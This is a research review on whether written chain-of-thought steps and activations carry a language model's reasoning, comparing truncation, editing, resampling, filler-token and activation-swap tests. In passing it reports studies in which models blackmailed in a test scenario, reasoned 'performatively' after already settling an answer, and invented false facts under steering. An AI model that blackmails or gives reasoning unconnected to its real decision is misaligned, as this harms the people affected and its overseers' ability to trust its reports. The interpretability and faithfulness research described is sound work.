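The truncation column shows how much each line raises the probability of 408 if the model has to answer immediately after it. The third line has the largest effect, because the model then has both products and can add them in a single pass. The perturbation column shows how much the probability falls if someone alters the line in the finished chain. The fourth line has the largest effect here, since it contains the answer. The resampling column shows how much each line raises the share of free continuations that reach 408. The plan has the largest effect on this measure, because without it this model sometimes uses a harder method and makes a mistake. Once the plan is written, the model nearly always writes the remaining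 lines correctly, so they add little.

The line "17 × 20 = 340" doesn't come first in any column, and it would count as unimportant on two of the tests. But if the experimenter changed the 340 to 350, deleted everything after that line and let the model continue, the model might well answer 418.

Bogdan and colleagues found the same disagreement between immediate answers and resampling in real reasoning chains. They also excluded every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, because resampling can detect almost nothing there. Many of the steps that look redundant come after that point.

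Perturbation can also understate a step's influence because the altered text doesn't fit what the model would have written. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other chains hardly changed how often the models blackmailed or blew the whistle. The models often ignored these sentences or soon wrote something that overrode them. Sentences with the same kind of meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour. So a model that ignores an experimenter's "17 × 20 = 350" might still have used its own 340.

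### A check that passes

The last line of the invented chain scores close to zero on all three tests. It confirms a result the model already has, so the answer is the same with or without it. But if the division had come out wrong, the model might have gone back and found a mistake. A step can therefore serve as a check even when it doesn't change the answer.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and its first result is right in 900. It checks every result, catches and corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes, and never rejects a right result. The checks raise its accuracy from 90% to 96%, but they change the answer in only 60 problems. A researcher who looked at each chain separately could call 94% of the checks decorative, even though removing all of them would lower accuracy by 6 percentage points. Shea's theory would count the checks differently, because it depends on what explains success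 across many inputs, including the ones where the first result was wrong.

Checks that change the model's result tend to fall before the commitment boundary, and checks that change nothing tend to fall after it, even if the model carries out both in the same way. This is because Scalena and colleagues place the boundary at the largest rise in confidence, leaving out chains whose confidence doesn't grow enough. If a check overturns the model's first result, the largest rise towards the final answer will usually come at or after that check. If the check confirms that result, the largest rise has usually happened already.

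In their data, gpt-oss-20b was confident of a different answer before the boundary in many of its chains on competition maths, and later dropped it. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often before the boundary as after it. We would expect both results if the model keeps checking throughout and sometimes finds a mistake.

A passed check can also affect when the model stops, which these tests don't measure. After "408 ÷ 24 = 17", the model may give its answer, whereas without that line it might have started another check. Early exit hides this effect because the experimenter decides when the model stops. On Millikan's view, the check could get its content from its role in stopping the model. Stopping leads to success only if the result is right, so the line would represent that 408 is correct.

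Models may still leave some of their checks unused. Zhao and colleagues found one check that hardly affected a model's confidence even after they corrupted its numbers, which is stronger evidence that the check was unused than if a correct check had changed nothing. But they also made the model answer immediately, so it couldn't respond to the failed check by reworking the problem. On Jia and Mu's easier problems, Gemma-2-9B usually reached the right answer despite a corrupted step, but it could have noticed the error or never needed the altered number.

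Experimenters could tell these cases apart by planting an error and letting the model write its own check. They could change "340 + 68 = 408" to "340 + 68 = 418" and delete everything after it. If the model then writes "418 ÷ 24 is about 17.4, so something is wrong", its check responds to the total. When the same kind of check passes on other problems, the pass carries information that the total is right. If the model instead writes "418 ÷ 24 = 17, so that's correct", it would probably have approved any total.

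## Whether the representation is the written word or the activations behind it

When a model adds 68 to the 340 it has written, the forward pass that does the addition attends at each layer to activations the network computed at the position of "340", not to the digits themselves. These activations depend on the digits and on all the text before them, so they might contain information that can't be read from the token alone, such as that 340 is the first of two partial products, or even what the total will be.

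So the vehicle could be either the token "340" or the activations at its position. Editing the text can't show which, because changing 340 to 350 also changes the activations there and at every later position. An answer of 418 could therefore be due to either change. To separate the two, experimenters have to change the activations and leave the words alone, as Zhao and colleagues did when they steered a model towards a decorative check. *Bypassing the Rationale* describes another version of this test, which replaces the activations at the reasoning tokens and compares the resulting drop in performance with the drop from matched control replacements.

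Often there is no need to choose between the written word and the activations behind it, because both can carry the same content. When a shopper reads "eggs" on a list, for example, both the ink and the image it forms on the retina can carry the same content, and the shopper uses both. The choice matters when the activations carry something that the words don't.

### Computing over dots

Filler tokens, such as dots or the counting tokens that helped GPT-6 Astra, are the clearest case. They are the same for every question, so they can't carry information about any particular one.

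In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots. A year later, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small networks could learn to use them, but only when trained on parallelizable reasoning for the same task. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) recount this history in *Reading Between the Dots* and credit Ryan Greenblatt with finding that recent commercial models benefit without special training. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that combine three facts rose from 18% to 34%.

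Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models arithmetic problems with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. These are some of their results, in percent correct:

| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | Nested arithmetic, filler | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | Four-digit multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
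| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on nested arithmetic, the most of any model, but this figure is less reliable because the model's interface doesn't let researchers insert the filler into its replies, which may have affected which replies they could compare. The choice of filler also matters. Counting didn't improve Qwen3-235B's multiplication, but some other fillers did when the prompt included ten worked examples. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions, with smaller models tending to gain more.

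A higher score with filler is not enough to show hidden reasoning. In one of their tests, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, and Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication remained. The network couldn't have worked on the question at the filler positions, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a change in how later positions spread their attention.

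Brauer and colleagues have better evidence because they looked at the activations. They asked two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" They read the activations with the logit lens, which treats activations from the middle of the network as if they came from the last layer and lists the tokens they would make most likely. With ten dots after the question, DeepSeek V3's activations tended to show the first atomic number at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so it had recalled both facts but failed to add them.

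A number that can be decoded from the activations may not affect anything. To test for an effect, researchers took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93 and some other fact plus 93. They then moved only the stored activations at the dots from one run into the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On small systems of equations, where the model has to calculate the hidden value instead of recalling it, the transplant changed the answer in 35% of cases but produced the other question's answer in only 6%.

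These rates are low, but the model could still attend to its own question, which supported a different answer. The location of the effect is more persuasive. In questions with two facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to decode produced 93% of the change in ranking, while replacing the other 41 had little effect.

In Harding's terms, the activations at the dots meet the Information criterion and at least partly meet Use. The dots themselves can't be the vehicle because they are the same in both runs. The same may be true of counting tokens, so the activations at a "7" in the filler could hold an atomic number while the "7" itself represents nothing. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts when told not to reason in words. In those attempts, writing 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29%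 to 46%.

Written steps still seem to work differently from dots. With dots, the intermediate values in the equations formed in the same order through the layers as when DeepSeek V3 answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues made this comparison on one task and don't claim that it shows two different algorithms. But we would expect some difference, because dots let the network do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. The next token is another dot whatever the network has computed, so the dots carry no result back to the first layer.

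### When the activations are ahead of the text

Activations can also hold something the text lacks when the model is writing ordinary sentences. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a chain of thought performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if still working it out. Goodfire, the company where most of them work, points out in its summary, also titled *Reasoning Theater*, that they don't mean the model is deceiving anyone.

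The researchers studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science problems. At many points in each chain of thought, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways: with a probe trained on its activations, by early exit (stopping the reasoning and making the model answer), and by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the text so far indicated an answer.

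On MMLU-Redux, the probe and early exit were well ahead of Gemini from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started close to chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how fast the probe and Gemini improved over the course of the reasoning, with 0 meaning equally fast. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the two datasets was smaller, at 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on the hard questions.

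In one chain, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned over 90% probability to R1's eventual answer before the reasoning began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another chain, about the output of a line of Python, the probe favoured the Python 2 answer until the 38th step, when R1 wrote that Python 3 behaves differently and the probe's prediction changed too.

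Goodfire reports that the successful probes combined activations from all positions so far, and that the best one averaged 88% accuracy on MMLU-Redux. Probes that used a single position never exceeded 32%, where guessing would give 25%. A single position may still hold the answer in some cases. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained simple probes on just the last token before the reasoning and concluded that models often settle on an answer by then. Their probes were always applied to that same position, whereas each single-position probe in the other study had to work anywhere in a long chain.

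All this shows that the information is present, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* goes further by steering the activations of Gemma-2 9B, an older Google model, towards a different answer. The steering affected both the reasoning and the final answer, and the model sometimes invented false facts to support a wrong answer. If activations can shape both the reasoning and the answer, the two may agree even when the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning.

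But the model may still be using the text even if its activations already contain the answer. Gemini's task was to report an answer only if the text indicated one, so the gap between Gemini's results and the probe's measures what can be read from the text. Suppose a small model has written "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68". A probe might find 408 in its activations before the model writes it. The reasoning would then look performative even if the model had got 408 from those two lines.

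Remarks such as "wait" also seem to reflect some real uncertainty. R1 changed course or reconsidered about half as often per step in chains where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout (0.020 times, compared with 0.045). However, these remarks didn't reliably occur near a shift in the probe's prediction.

### Timing and causal importance

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model commits to an answer with when its written reasoning states it, testing nine open models on seven sets of problems. They used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer after each step, and treated the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They also checked whether the text had stated the answer by that step. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

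Of about 168,000 detected mismatches, 58% were what the paper calls confabulated steps, in which the probability barely changes. Despite the name, the paper says it isn't making a strong claim about whether these steps have a computational role that its measure misses. It describes its agreement score as a timing metric, distinct from measures of how important a step is.

In ProsQA, one of the paper's problem sets, the model must plan a route through a graph. The tested models solved almost none of these problems without written reasoning and more than 94% with it, yet their timing scores were all below 35%. So the text can be essential even when its timing rarely matches that of the activations.

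The category of confabulated steps is also broader than its name suggests. It includes any mismatch in which the probability changes by less than 0.02, which would include steps where the text has already stated the answer and the probability stays low. About 85% of these steps came from chains in which the model had not committed to an answer two or more steps before the text gave it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that most mismatches occur after the model has settled on an answer.

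Li, Yang and colleagues ran separate tests of whether steps that met only the "confabulated" criterion were causally important. Replacing the text of these steps with text from elsewhere lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Stopping the reasoning at one of these steps gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than stopping at a random step, but this could partly reflect position, if these steps tend to come late in the chain. The replacement result is better evidence that many of these steps contribute little, though other steps may have made up for the ones that changed.

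### The case for starting with latent states

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should by default study reasoning in the activations, or latent states. Wang distinguishes three possible explanations for why extra reasoning helps: the meaning of the visible text, the sequence of latent states that carry intermediate commitments, and the amount of serial computation. Most experiments change all three at once. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning gives it both meaningful text and more computation.

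Wang thinks the evidence is mostly against the meaning of the text being the main explanation, because chains of thought are often unfaithful and the model often commits to an answer in its activations before it does in the text. If meaning were the main explanation, changing a relevant step should reliably change the answer, and the model should commit to an answer at the same point in its activations as in the text. Computation alone would explain why filler helps, but not why steering a few features can improve reasoning. Latent states fit all these findings, so Wang treats them as the best working hypothesis, though further experiments could overturn it.

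Wang also compared methods that use text, latent states or extra computation, testing them on three models with equal total compute. Latent methods led by 1.9 points on grade-school maths, and extra-computation methods led by 3.4 points on competition maths. Text-based methods led by 2.3 points on questions that draw on several documents, where the model had to follow a written plan to retrieve the documents.

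Wang also compared corrupting the text while preserving the relevant activations with corrupting those activations while preserving the text. Corrupting the text did less damage on the grade-school problems, by 4.9 points, but more on the document questions, by 1.9 points. These modest differences suggest that whether the text or the activations matter more depends on the task.

*State over Tokens* supports the reply that the text carries the reasoning forward, while latent states are how the network gets from one piece of text to the next. Only the text, including the token the software has just picked, is fixed between two passes, so the network must recompute whatever it worked out but didn't write down.

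In practice, the software stores the activations, so later passes can attend to an unwritten result, such as the atomic numbers at the dots in Brauer and colleagues' study. But they can use it only in layers above the one that produced it. If the network works out 340 in layer 40 and writes a dot, later positions can use that result only from layer 41 upwards, whereas if it writes "340", the next pass has the number from the first layer.

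The random choice of tokens gives the reply further support. Suppose the network gives 340 a probability of 95% and 350 a probability of 1%, and the software happens to pick 350. Nothing in the earlier activations favoured 350, so if the model goes on to answer 418, the written token has done more than report a latent state. (The activations at the new token's position could still be the vehicle.)

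Wang's three explanations leave out the possibility that tokens carry results in a private code. The first explanation concerns the *meaning* of the text, so evidence that the ordinary meaning matters little doesn't show that the written tokens matter little.

### Reasoning without words

Some models reason without writing words. In a method called Coconut, the network uses its top-layer activations at one position as the input to the next, in place of a token. CODI does this too, but trains the model to match the activations of a model that reasons in words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a halfway case in which the model writes special tokens that aren't words in any human language.

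In Coconut and CODI, the representation has to be the activations because nothing else passes from one step to the next. These activations also carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, which only a written token can do in an ordinary model, so carrying the result doesn't require words.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested such steps in small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The researchers set one of each model's six latent steps to zero and let the rest of the computation continue. On grade-school maths, this changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several cases, and some steps mattered more than others. On everyday questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Most answers stayed the same, but the other steps may have made up for the missing one, as with written steps. A vector of zeros is also unlike anything the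 model would produce itself.

They then measured how strongly changing one step affected each later step. In models that reasoned in words, each step mostly influenced the next one. Latent steps often influenced distant steps directly, and in Coconut the early steps often affected the last step most. Six latent steps therefore don't necessarily correspond to six successive lines of working.

Another of their results shows that the point at which a model appears to settle on an answer can depend on the early-answer probe used. On yes-or-no questions where the model's answer varied from run to run, they used two methods to estimate its support for each answer after every latent step. Scoring the two answers in a fixed template suggested that the model had almost settled on one from the start. Reading the latent state in a separate context showed considerable support for both answers until the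 last step.

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, ask what a latent thought would need to be like to replace written reasoning. They propose four properties and prove that, for a finite set of inputs, a system of latent thoughts is valid in their sense exactly when it has all four in their strongest form. Here is how they might apply to a vector that replaces the line "17 × 20 = 340":

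| Property | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Later text is as probable after the vector as after the words | The model is as likely to continue to 408 |
| Minimality | The vector keeps only what the output needs | It leaves out an irrelevant remark in the question |
| Separability | Different outputs have distinguishable vectors | It differs from the vector for "17 × 30 = 510" |
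| Stability | Outputs with the same meaning share a vector, which also preserves any uncertainty between answers | "Twenty seventeens make 340" has the same vector |

To measure causality, they compare the probabilities of later tokens after the written reasoning with those after the vector $\mathbf{T}$, and then with those after nothing at all ($\varnothing$). With $\mathrm{KL}$ as the average difference from the written version, the share of the reasoning that the vector recovers is

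$$R(\mathbf{T}) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{T})}{\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)}$$

If leaving the line out gives a difference of 2 and the vector reduces it to 0.5, the vector recovers 75% of the line's effect. Seddik and Fard tried random vectors and vectors from other questions as controls.

Three methods that add latent steps without further training failed on all four properties. The little reasoning they recovered wasn't specific to the question, since a vector from another question worked about as well. CODI and a related trained method, SIM-CoT, satisfied every property except minimality. A third trained method, CoLaR, satisfied only separability and stability.

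These properties don't make a latent thought a representation in Martínez's or Shea's sense, because the standard is what the model would have written, true or not. A vector that perfectly reproduced the effect of the false equation "17 × 20 = 360" would get full marks for causality. Seddik and Fard also deliberately leave out whether people can read the thought, which they regard as a property of the observer, like the forester's ability to read tree rings.

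Stability is the most useful of the four for ordinary written steps. Egan's account of the three wordings depended on finding a shared state inside the network. If "340", "three hundred and forty" and "half of 680" all led to the same activations, and moving those activations into another run changed that run's answer to match, the activations would be a better candidate for the vehicle than any of the strings. Seddik and Fard do not yet have a way to measure whether different wordings share a vector, because the methods they examined produce only one latent thought per question.

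## Which interventions would settle the question

Finding the number 340 in a line of text, or in the activations behind it, doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, someone could work out the word they spelled from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something in it.

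Millière and Buckner, like Geiger, Harding and Icard, take an interventionist view of causation, on which a good test changes one thing and leaves everything else fixed. They add that the resulting change in the model's behaviour must fit the hypothesis about what the model represents, and must not be explainable as the effect of merely disturbing the network. These conditions are hard to meet with a written step such as "17 × 20 = 340", because changing a number also makes the equation false and produces a line the model would probably not have written.

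### Six tests

Suppose a small model has written "17 × 20 = 340" and still has to work out 17 × 4 and add the two products. Experimenters could try six things:

1. **Directed edit.** They change 340 to 350 and let the model finish. An answer of 418 means that the model carried the value forward. An answer of 408 means that it ignored the line or worked out the product again, and any other answer suggests that the edit disrupted the text.
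2. **Rewording.** They replace the line with "twenty seventeens make 340".
3. **Transplant.** They replace the line with one that a person or another model wrote for the same problem.
4. **Blocking.** They leave the line in place but stop all later positions from attending to it.
5. **Activation swap.** They leave the word "340" in place but replace the activations behind it with those from another problem, 35 × 14, where the model wrote "35 × 10 = 350".
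6. **Correction.** They find a run in which the model wrote 360 by mistake, change it to 340, and see whether the answer improves. This is Harding's correct intervention, applied to text.

The next table gives the expected answers under four hypotheses about how the model treats the line. Under the second hypothesis, the model writes every number 10 too high, as in Levy and colleagues' program, so its own line would read "17 × 20 = 350". The table assumes that the line is the model's only source for 340, except in the case where nothing uses the line.

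| Test | Plain reading | Code, 10 too high | Only the room matters | Nothing uses the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed edit (number raised by 10) | 418 | 418 | 408 | 408 |
| Rewording | 408 | 408 | 408 | 408 |
| Transplant of a person's line | 408 | 398 | 408 | 408 |
| Blocking | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 408 |
| Activation swap | 418 | 418 | 408 or 418 | 408 |
| Correction to 340 | 408 | 398 | No change | No change |

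If the written step helps only by giving the model room to compute, the activation swap may or may not change the answer, because the activations at those positions might hold the product whatever the words are. Rewording can reveal a model that depends on the exact string, because that model would start to make mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish between the columns, which all have 408. Experimenters can also combine rewording with the directed edit by writing "half of 700".

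### A code that a directed edit can miss

Let $w$ be the number on the page and $r(w)$ the number that the model takes from it, so that its answer is $r(w) + 68$. With plain reading, $r(w) = w$. With the code, $r(w) = w - 10$. A directed edit that raises the written number by 10 changes the answer by

$$r(w + 10) - r(w) = 10$$

in both cases, so it looks like plain reading. In this simple problem, an attentive experimenter would still notice something odd. The model's line would say 350, the edited line would say 360, and 360 + 68 is 428, not 418. In a long chain where nobody knows exactly how the model combines its numbers, the size of the change may be all there is to go on.

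A transplant measures $r(340)$ directly. If a person's plain 340 were put into the coded model's reasoning, the model would treat it as 330 and answer 398, just as the Catalan program would treat a plain 5 as −5.

The transplant is also inconclusive on its own, because an answer of 408 fits both plain reading and not reading at all. Among the four hypotheses, only plain reading predicts 418 after the directed edit and 408 after the transplant. The directed edit alone can rule out some codes. For example, if the model wrote every number at twice its value, adding 10 to the line would add only 5 to the answer.

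*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports a transplant of this kind, in which an earlier and a later checkpoint swapped reasoning on 100 addition problems. The earlier checkpoint got 89% right after its own complete reasoning and 96% right after the later checkpoint's. The supplied chains ended in the right answer 90% and 97% of the time, so it may simply have copied the answer. After only the first two thirds of the reasoning, it got 19% right with its own text and 22% with the later checkpoint's. A sharper test would stop the transplanted text at one intermediate number, with the answer each hypothesis implies worked out in advance.

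### What would count as a representation

None of the philosophical views predicts how a particular model will behave. Each has a different standard for what the tests would have to show:

| View | Results that would support calling the line a representation | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effect is enough | Any answer but 408 after the directed edit or blocking | Nothing |
| Shea | Answers that move with the number across many problems, and more right answers after corrections | Training made answering correctly a task function |
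| Millikan | Later passes that use the number in a way that leads to right answers when it is correct | Training fitted the writing and the reading to each other |
| Egan | A description in terms of 340 that predicts the answers | The description is useful to someone |

A coded line could meet any of these standards, whereas a line that only provides room would meet just the first.

### When the model notices the edit

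In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, researchers altered reasoning chains from nine open models, using only problems that all nine had solved. The alterations included wrong steps, invented facts and unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers sampled eight continuations from each altered chain, and in most cases the majority still reached the right answer.

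False or irrelevant insertions often prompted remarks such as "wait" and could make a chain more than three times as long, effects that the answers alone don't show. If a model writes "17 × 20 is 340, not 350", it has compared the number in the text with the correct one. The repair is therefore evidence that the model read the line, even though the answer is still 408.

Experimenters need to distinguish cases where the model repairs an error from cases where it simply carries on. Jia and Mu sorted Gemma-2-9B's continuations by whether they carried the error through, explicitly corrected it, or silently continued with the right reasoning. On GSM8K, 94.5% silently continued with the right reasoning and only 1.6% contained an explicit correction.

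A language model did most of the sorting, and the share of recoveries it classified as silent rather than as corrections ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions. Two people who sorted 500 continuations by a written definition agreed on 97.4% of them, and agreed in every case about whether the error had carried through. People can evidently draw the distinction, but experimenters shouldn't rely on a judge model to draw it without checking its classifications.

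A silent recovery is still ambiguous, because the model may have detected the error without mentioning it. Jia and Mu say that making the model continue from the altered step stops it from working out the answer again from the question. But the question is still in the text, and they attribute the GSM8K result to arithmetic shortcuts that bypass the altered step.

Wrong answers can be ambiguous too. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write an opening step with exactly one subtle error for each of 100 maths problems. A model should get the problem right if it detects the error and wrong if it follows the error, but it could also get the problem wrong because the odd opening confused it. To rule out confusion, experimenters would have to calculate the answer that each error implies, as Zhu and colleagues did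 for altered digits and carries.

### Text the model wouldn't have written

In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, Macar and colleagues had the model continue many times from the point of insertion and kept the sentences with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had more effect than sentences from elsewhere.

They also examined the text right around each insertion, both in these scenarios and in maths problems. The table shows the percentage of insertions after which the model continued its previous line of reasoning without acknowledging the new sentence:

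| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Same model, another chain | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

In the two decision scenarios, the models ignored resampled sentences least. In maths, they ignored resampled sentences most and the researchers' own sentences least, although resampled sentences still had the largest average effect (3.84 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.49 for the researchers' own). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. Hand edits to arithmetic may therefore be less of a problem than the blackmail results imply. However, these tests inserted whole sentences, so the results aren't direct evidence of what happens when someone changes 340 to 350.

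Writing a sentence to which the model assigns high probability also isn't enough. Macar and colleagues had an AI agent compose insertions while it could see the model's token probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled ones.

Resampling could also work for numbers. If the model gives 350 a probability of 1% after "17 × 20 =", about 100 of 10,000 continuations would contain that error without anyone editing the text. The text before the number is the same in every continuation, and random sampling alone determines whether the model writes 340 or 350. This makes resampling a randomised experiment, but it takes a lot of compute. It also can't test a value that the model never writes, and neither can self-advantage, the measure in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, because it uses only steps that the model wrote.

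Even a careful rewording can change how a model reasons. In the robustness study of nine models, paraphrasing lowered accuracy, although the researchers had compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to confirm that the meaning was the same. The drop could have causes other than a code in the wording. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, and phrases like "let me check" may prompt a model to find its mistakes. The paraphraser also rewrote every step of the chain so far, whereas the other interventions altered only the most recent one.

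### Other sources of the same number

A model can also answer 408 after the directed edit because it has gone back to the question. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, provides evidence that models do something like this. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B problems whose answer depends on a number *b*, which is the sum or difference of two digits, and moved activations from one problem in a pair into the other.

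When the model wrote *b* down first, replacing the part of the activations that encoded *b* at the written digit changed the answer accordingly in 81% of pairs. Merin regards this result as close to guaranteed and uses it to check that the method works. The interesting comparison is with direct answers, where the model never wrote *b*. Merin then replaced all the activations at the five positions between the equation for *b* and the position just before the answer. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of the answers were those that a stored *b* would predict. Replacing the activations at one of the original digits gave the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs. The model seems to have gone back to the digits in the question instead of keeping *b* as a separate result. (In pairs designed to detect a stored final answer, the five positions had an effect in about 8% of cases, so the model may have been carrying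 something weakly.)

For the running example, experimenters could let the model write "First part: 340" and "Second part: 68", then block all later access to the question. If the model still answers 408, the numbers must have come from what it wrote. If they change 340 to 350 and the model answers 418, it can't have ignored the line or corrected it from the question.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) shows why the other source, here the instruction, matters in a correction test too. The paper is about a robot policy, a model that turns images and an instruction into movements and writes its reasoning first. When researchers replaced one thing named in the instruction with another, and the policy reasoned from the wrong instruction, its success rate fell by 85.8 points to 11.5%. Inserting the right reasoning while leaving the instruction wrong raised it to 59.3%. The researchers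 had expected to come within 5 to 15 points of normal performance, but a gap of 38 points remained. The reasoning clearly affected what the robot did. The most likely reason for the remaining gap is that the policy also followed the instruction directly.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Reviewers can check whether an edit has had unintended effects on the text. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), two annotators checked each of 120 altered chains to confirm that the edit had introduced the intended kind of error and no other, and that the text was still coherent. Experimenters could check edited arithmetic the same way.

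Nobody can check activations by reading them. In Merin's arithmetic problems, activations that seemed to encode *b* also contained a copy of a digit from the question. Swapping these activations before the model had written *b* changed the *b* it wrote in 30% of pairs, but in only 2% once Merin removed the copied digit from the swap. Nearly all of the apparent effect came from the copy, although a probe would have indicated that *b* was present.

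Swapped activations might also contain the other problem's final answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test of this in which a model tracked a state through a series of moves, in two systems with eight possible states each. The researchers edited the activations at the token for the current state. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one system and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% without the edit.

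The researchers then set up cases where the edit could have imported a ready-made continuation that differed from the result of the model's own next move. In the first system, the model followed its own move in 80% of these cases and the imported continuation in 20%, so the edit had mostly supplied a state for the model to compute with. Using 35 × 14 in the activation swap allows a similar check. The model answers 418 if it takes the 350 and adds its own 68, or 490 if it takes the total for 35 × 14.

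### When a swap has no effect

An activation swap may change nothing because it was made in the wrong place. Merin also asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a given city lies. The model never writes the country's name. When Merin swapped the part of the activations at the city's name that encoded the country, the model gave the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country at least 92% of the time through most of the network, but swapping the country information there never changed the answer. Merin therefore recommends accepting a negative result only alongside a positive control, a case with a similar distance and signal strength where the same method is known to work.

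A swap can also come too late to change the model's answer. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes changing the stored activations for a single field of a prompt while the activations at later positions still held conclusions based on the old value. Qwen3-8B recovered the right decision when it reasoned in writing (a score of 1.00), but kept to the old conclusion when it answered without a chain of thought (0.00). If experimenters replace the activations at "340" after the model has processed several more lines, they should recompute the activations at those lines too.

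Jia and Mu's steering results show how hard it can be to interpret a failed intervention. The researchers could predict from Gemma's activations, much better than chance, whether an error would carry through, but steering the model along the same directions mostly didn't change its behavior. Those directions may only have been by-products of the process that determines whether an error carries through, or the researchers may have steered along too few of them. Steering along eight directions instead of one reversed about a quarter of the cases in which an error had carried through.

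### A hundred edits

Imagine 100 word problems that a small model solves correctly after writing a correct first partial product. Each also mentions an irrelevant year, as in "A hall built in 1962 has 17 rows of 24 chairs", and the model's reasoning repeats the year. The experimenters raise the partial product by 10, delete the text after it and let the model finish. As a control, they do the same with the year. These results are invented:

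| Final answer | Partial product raised by 10 | Year raised by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten higher | 62 | 0 |
| Unchanged, with a written correction | 9 | 1 |
| Unchanged, with no correction | 14 | 93 |
| Something else | 15 | 6 |

The control shows that changing a number alters about 6 answers in 100, regardless of what the number means. If it had altered 70, we could learn very little from the edits to the partial product. The predicted answer appeared in 62 of the 100 problems when the partial product was edited, and in none when the control number was edited. With only 100 problems, the true rate for the partial-product edits could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 71%.

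On the causal view, the model uses the line, since 77 answers changed, compared with 6 in the control. The 15 unpredictable answers count as evidence for this as much as the 62 predicted ones.

Someone applying Shea's theory would give the 62 cases more weight. Accuracy fell from 100% to 23%, mostly as we would expect if correct partial products explain the model's success. The verdict would apply to this kind of line in general, so the 14 silent recoveries needn't count against it if the model has a backup method. But these edits, like the earlier ones that put in wrong numbers, can't show whether the line represents the true product or the number people usually write.

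A follower of Millikan could add the 9 written corrections to the 62, for a total of 71 problems in which something acted as a consumer of the number, because later passes also responded to the product written in the line in those 9 cases. The follower would still have to ask how the model learned to do this, because if it had only been through pre-training, its lines might be closer to cues than to messages.

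Egan could point out that the gloss is worth having because it predicts so many of the answers. One short rule, "add the second product to the number in the line", predicts 62 of them, and adding "unless the model detects a mistake" covers the 9 corrections.

### Disagreements that would remain

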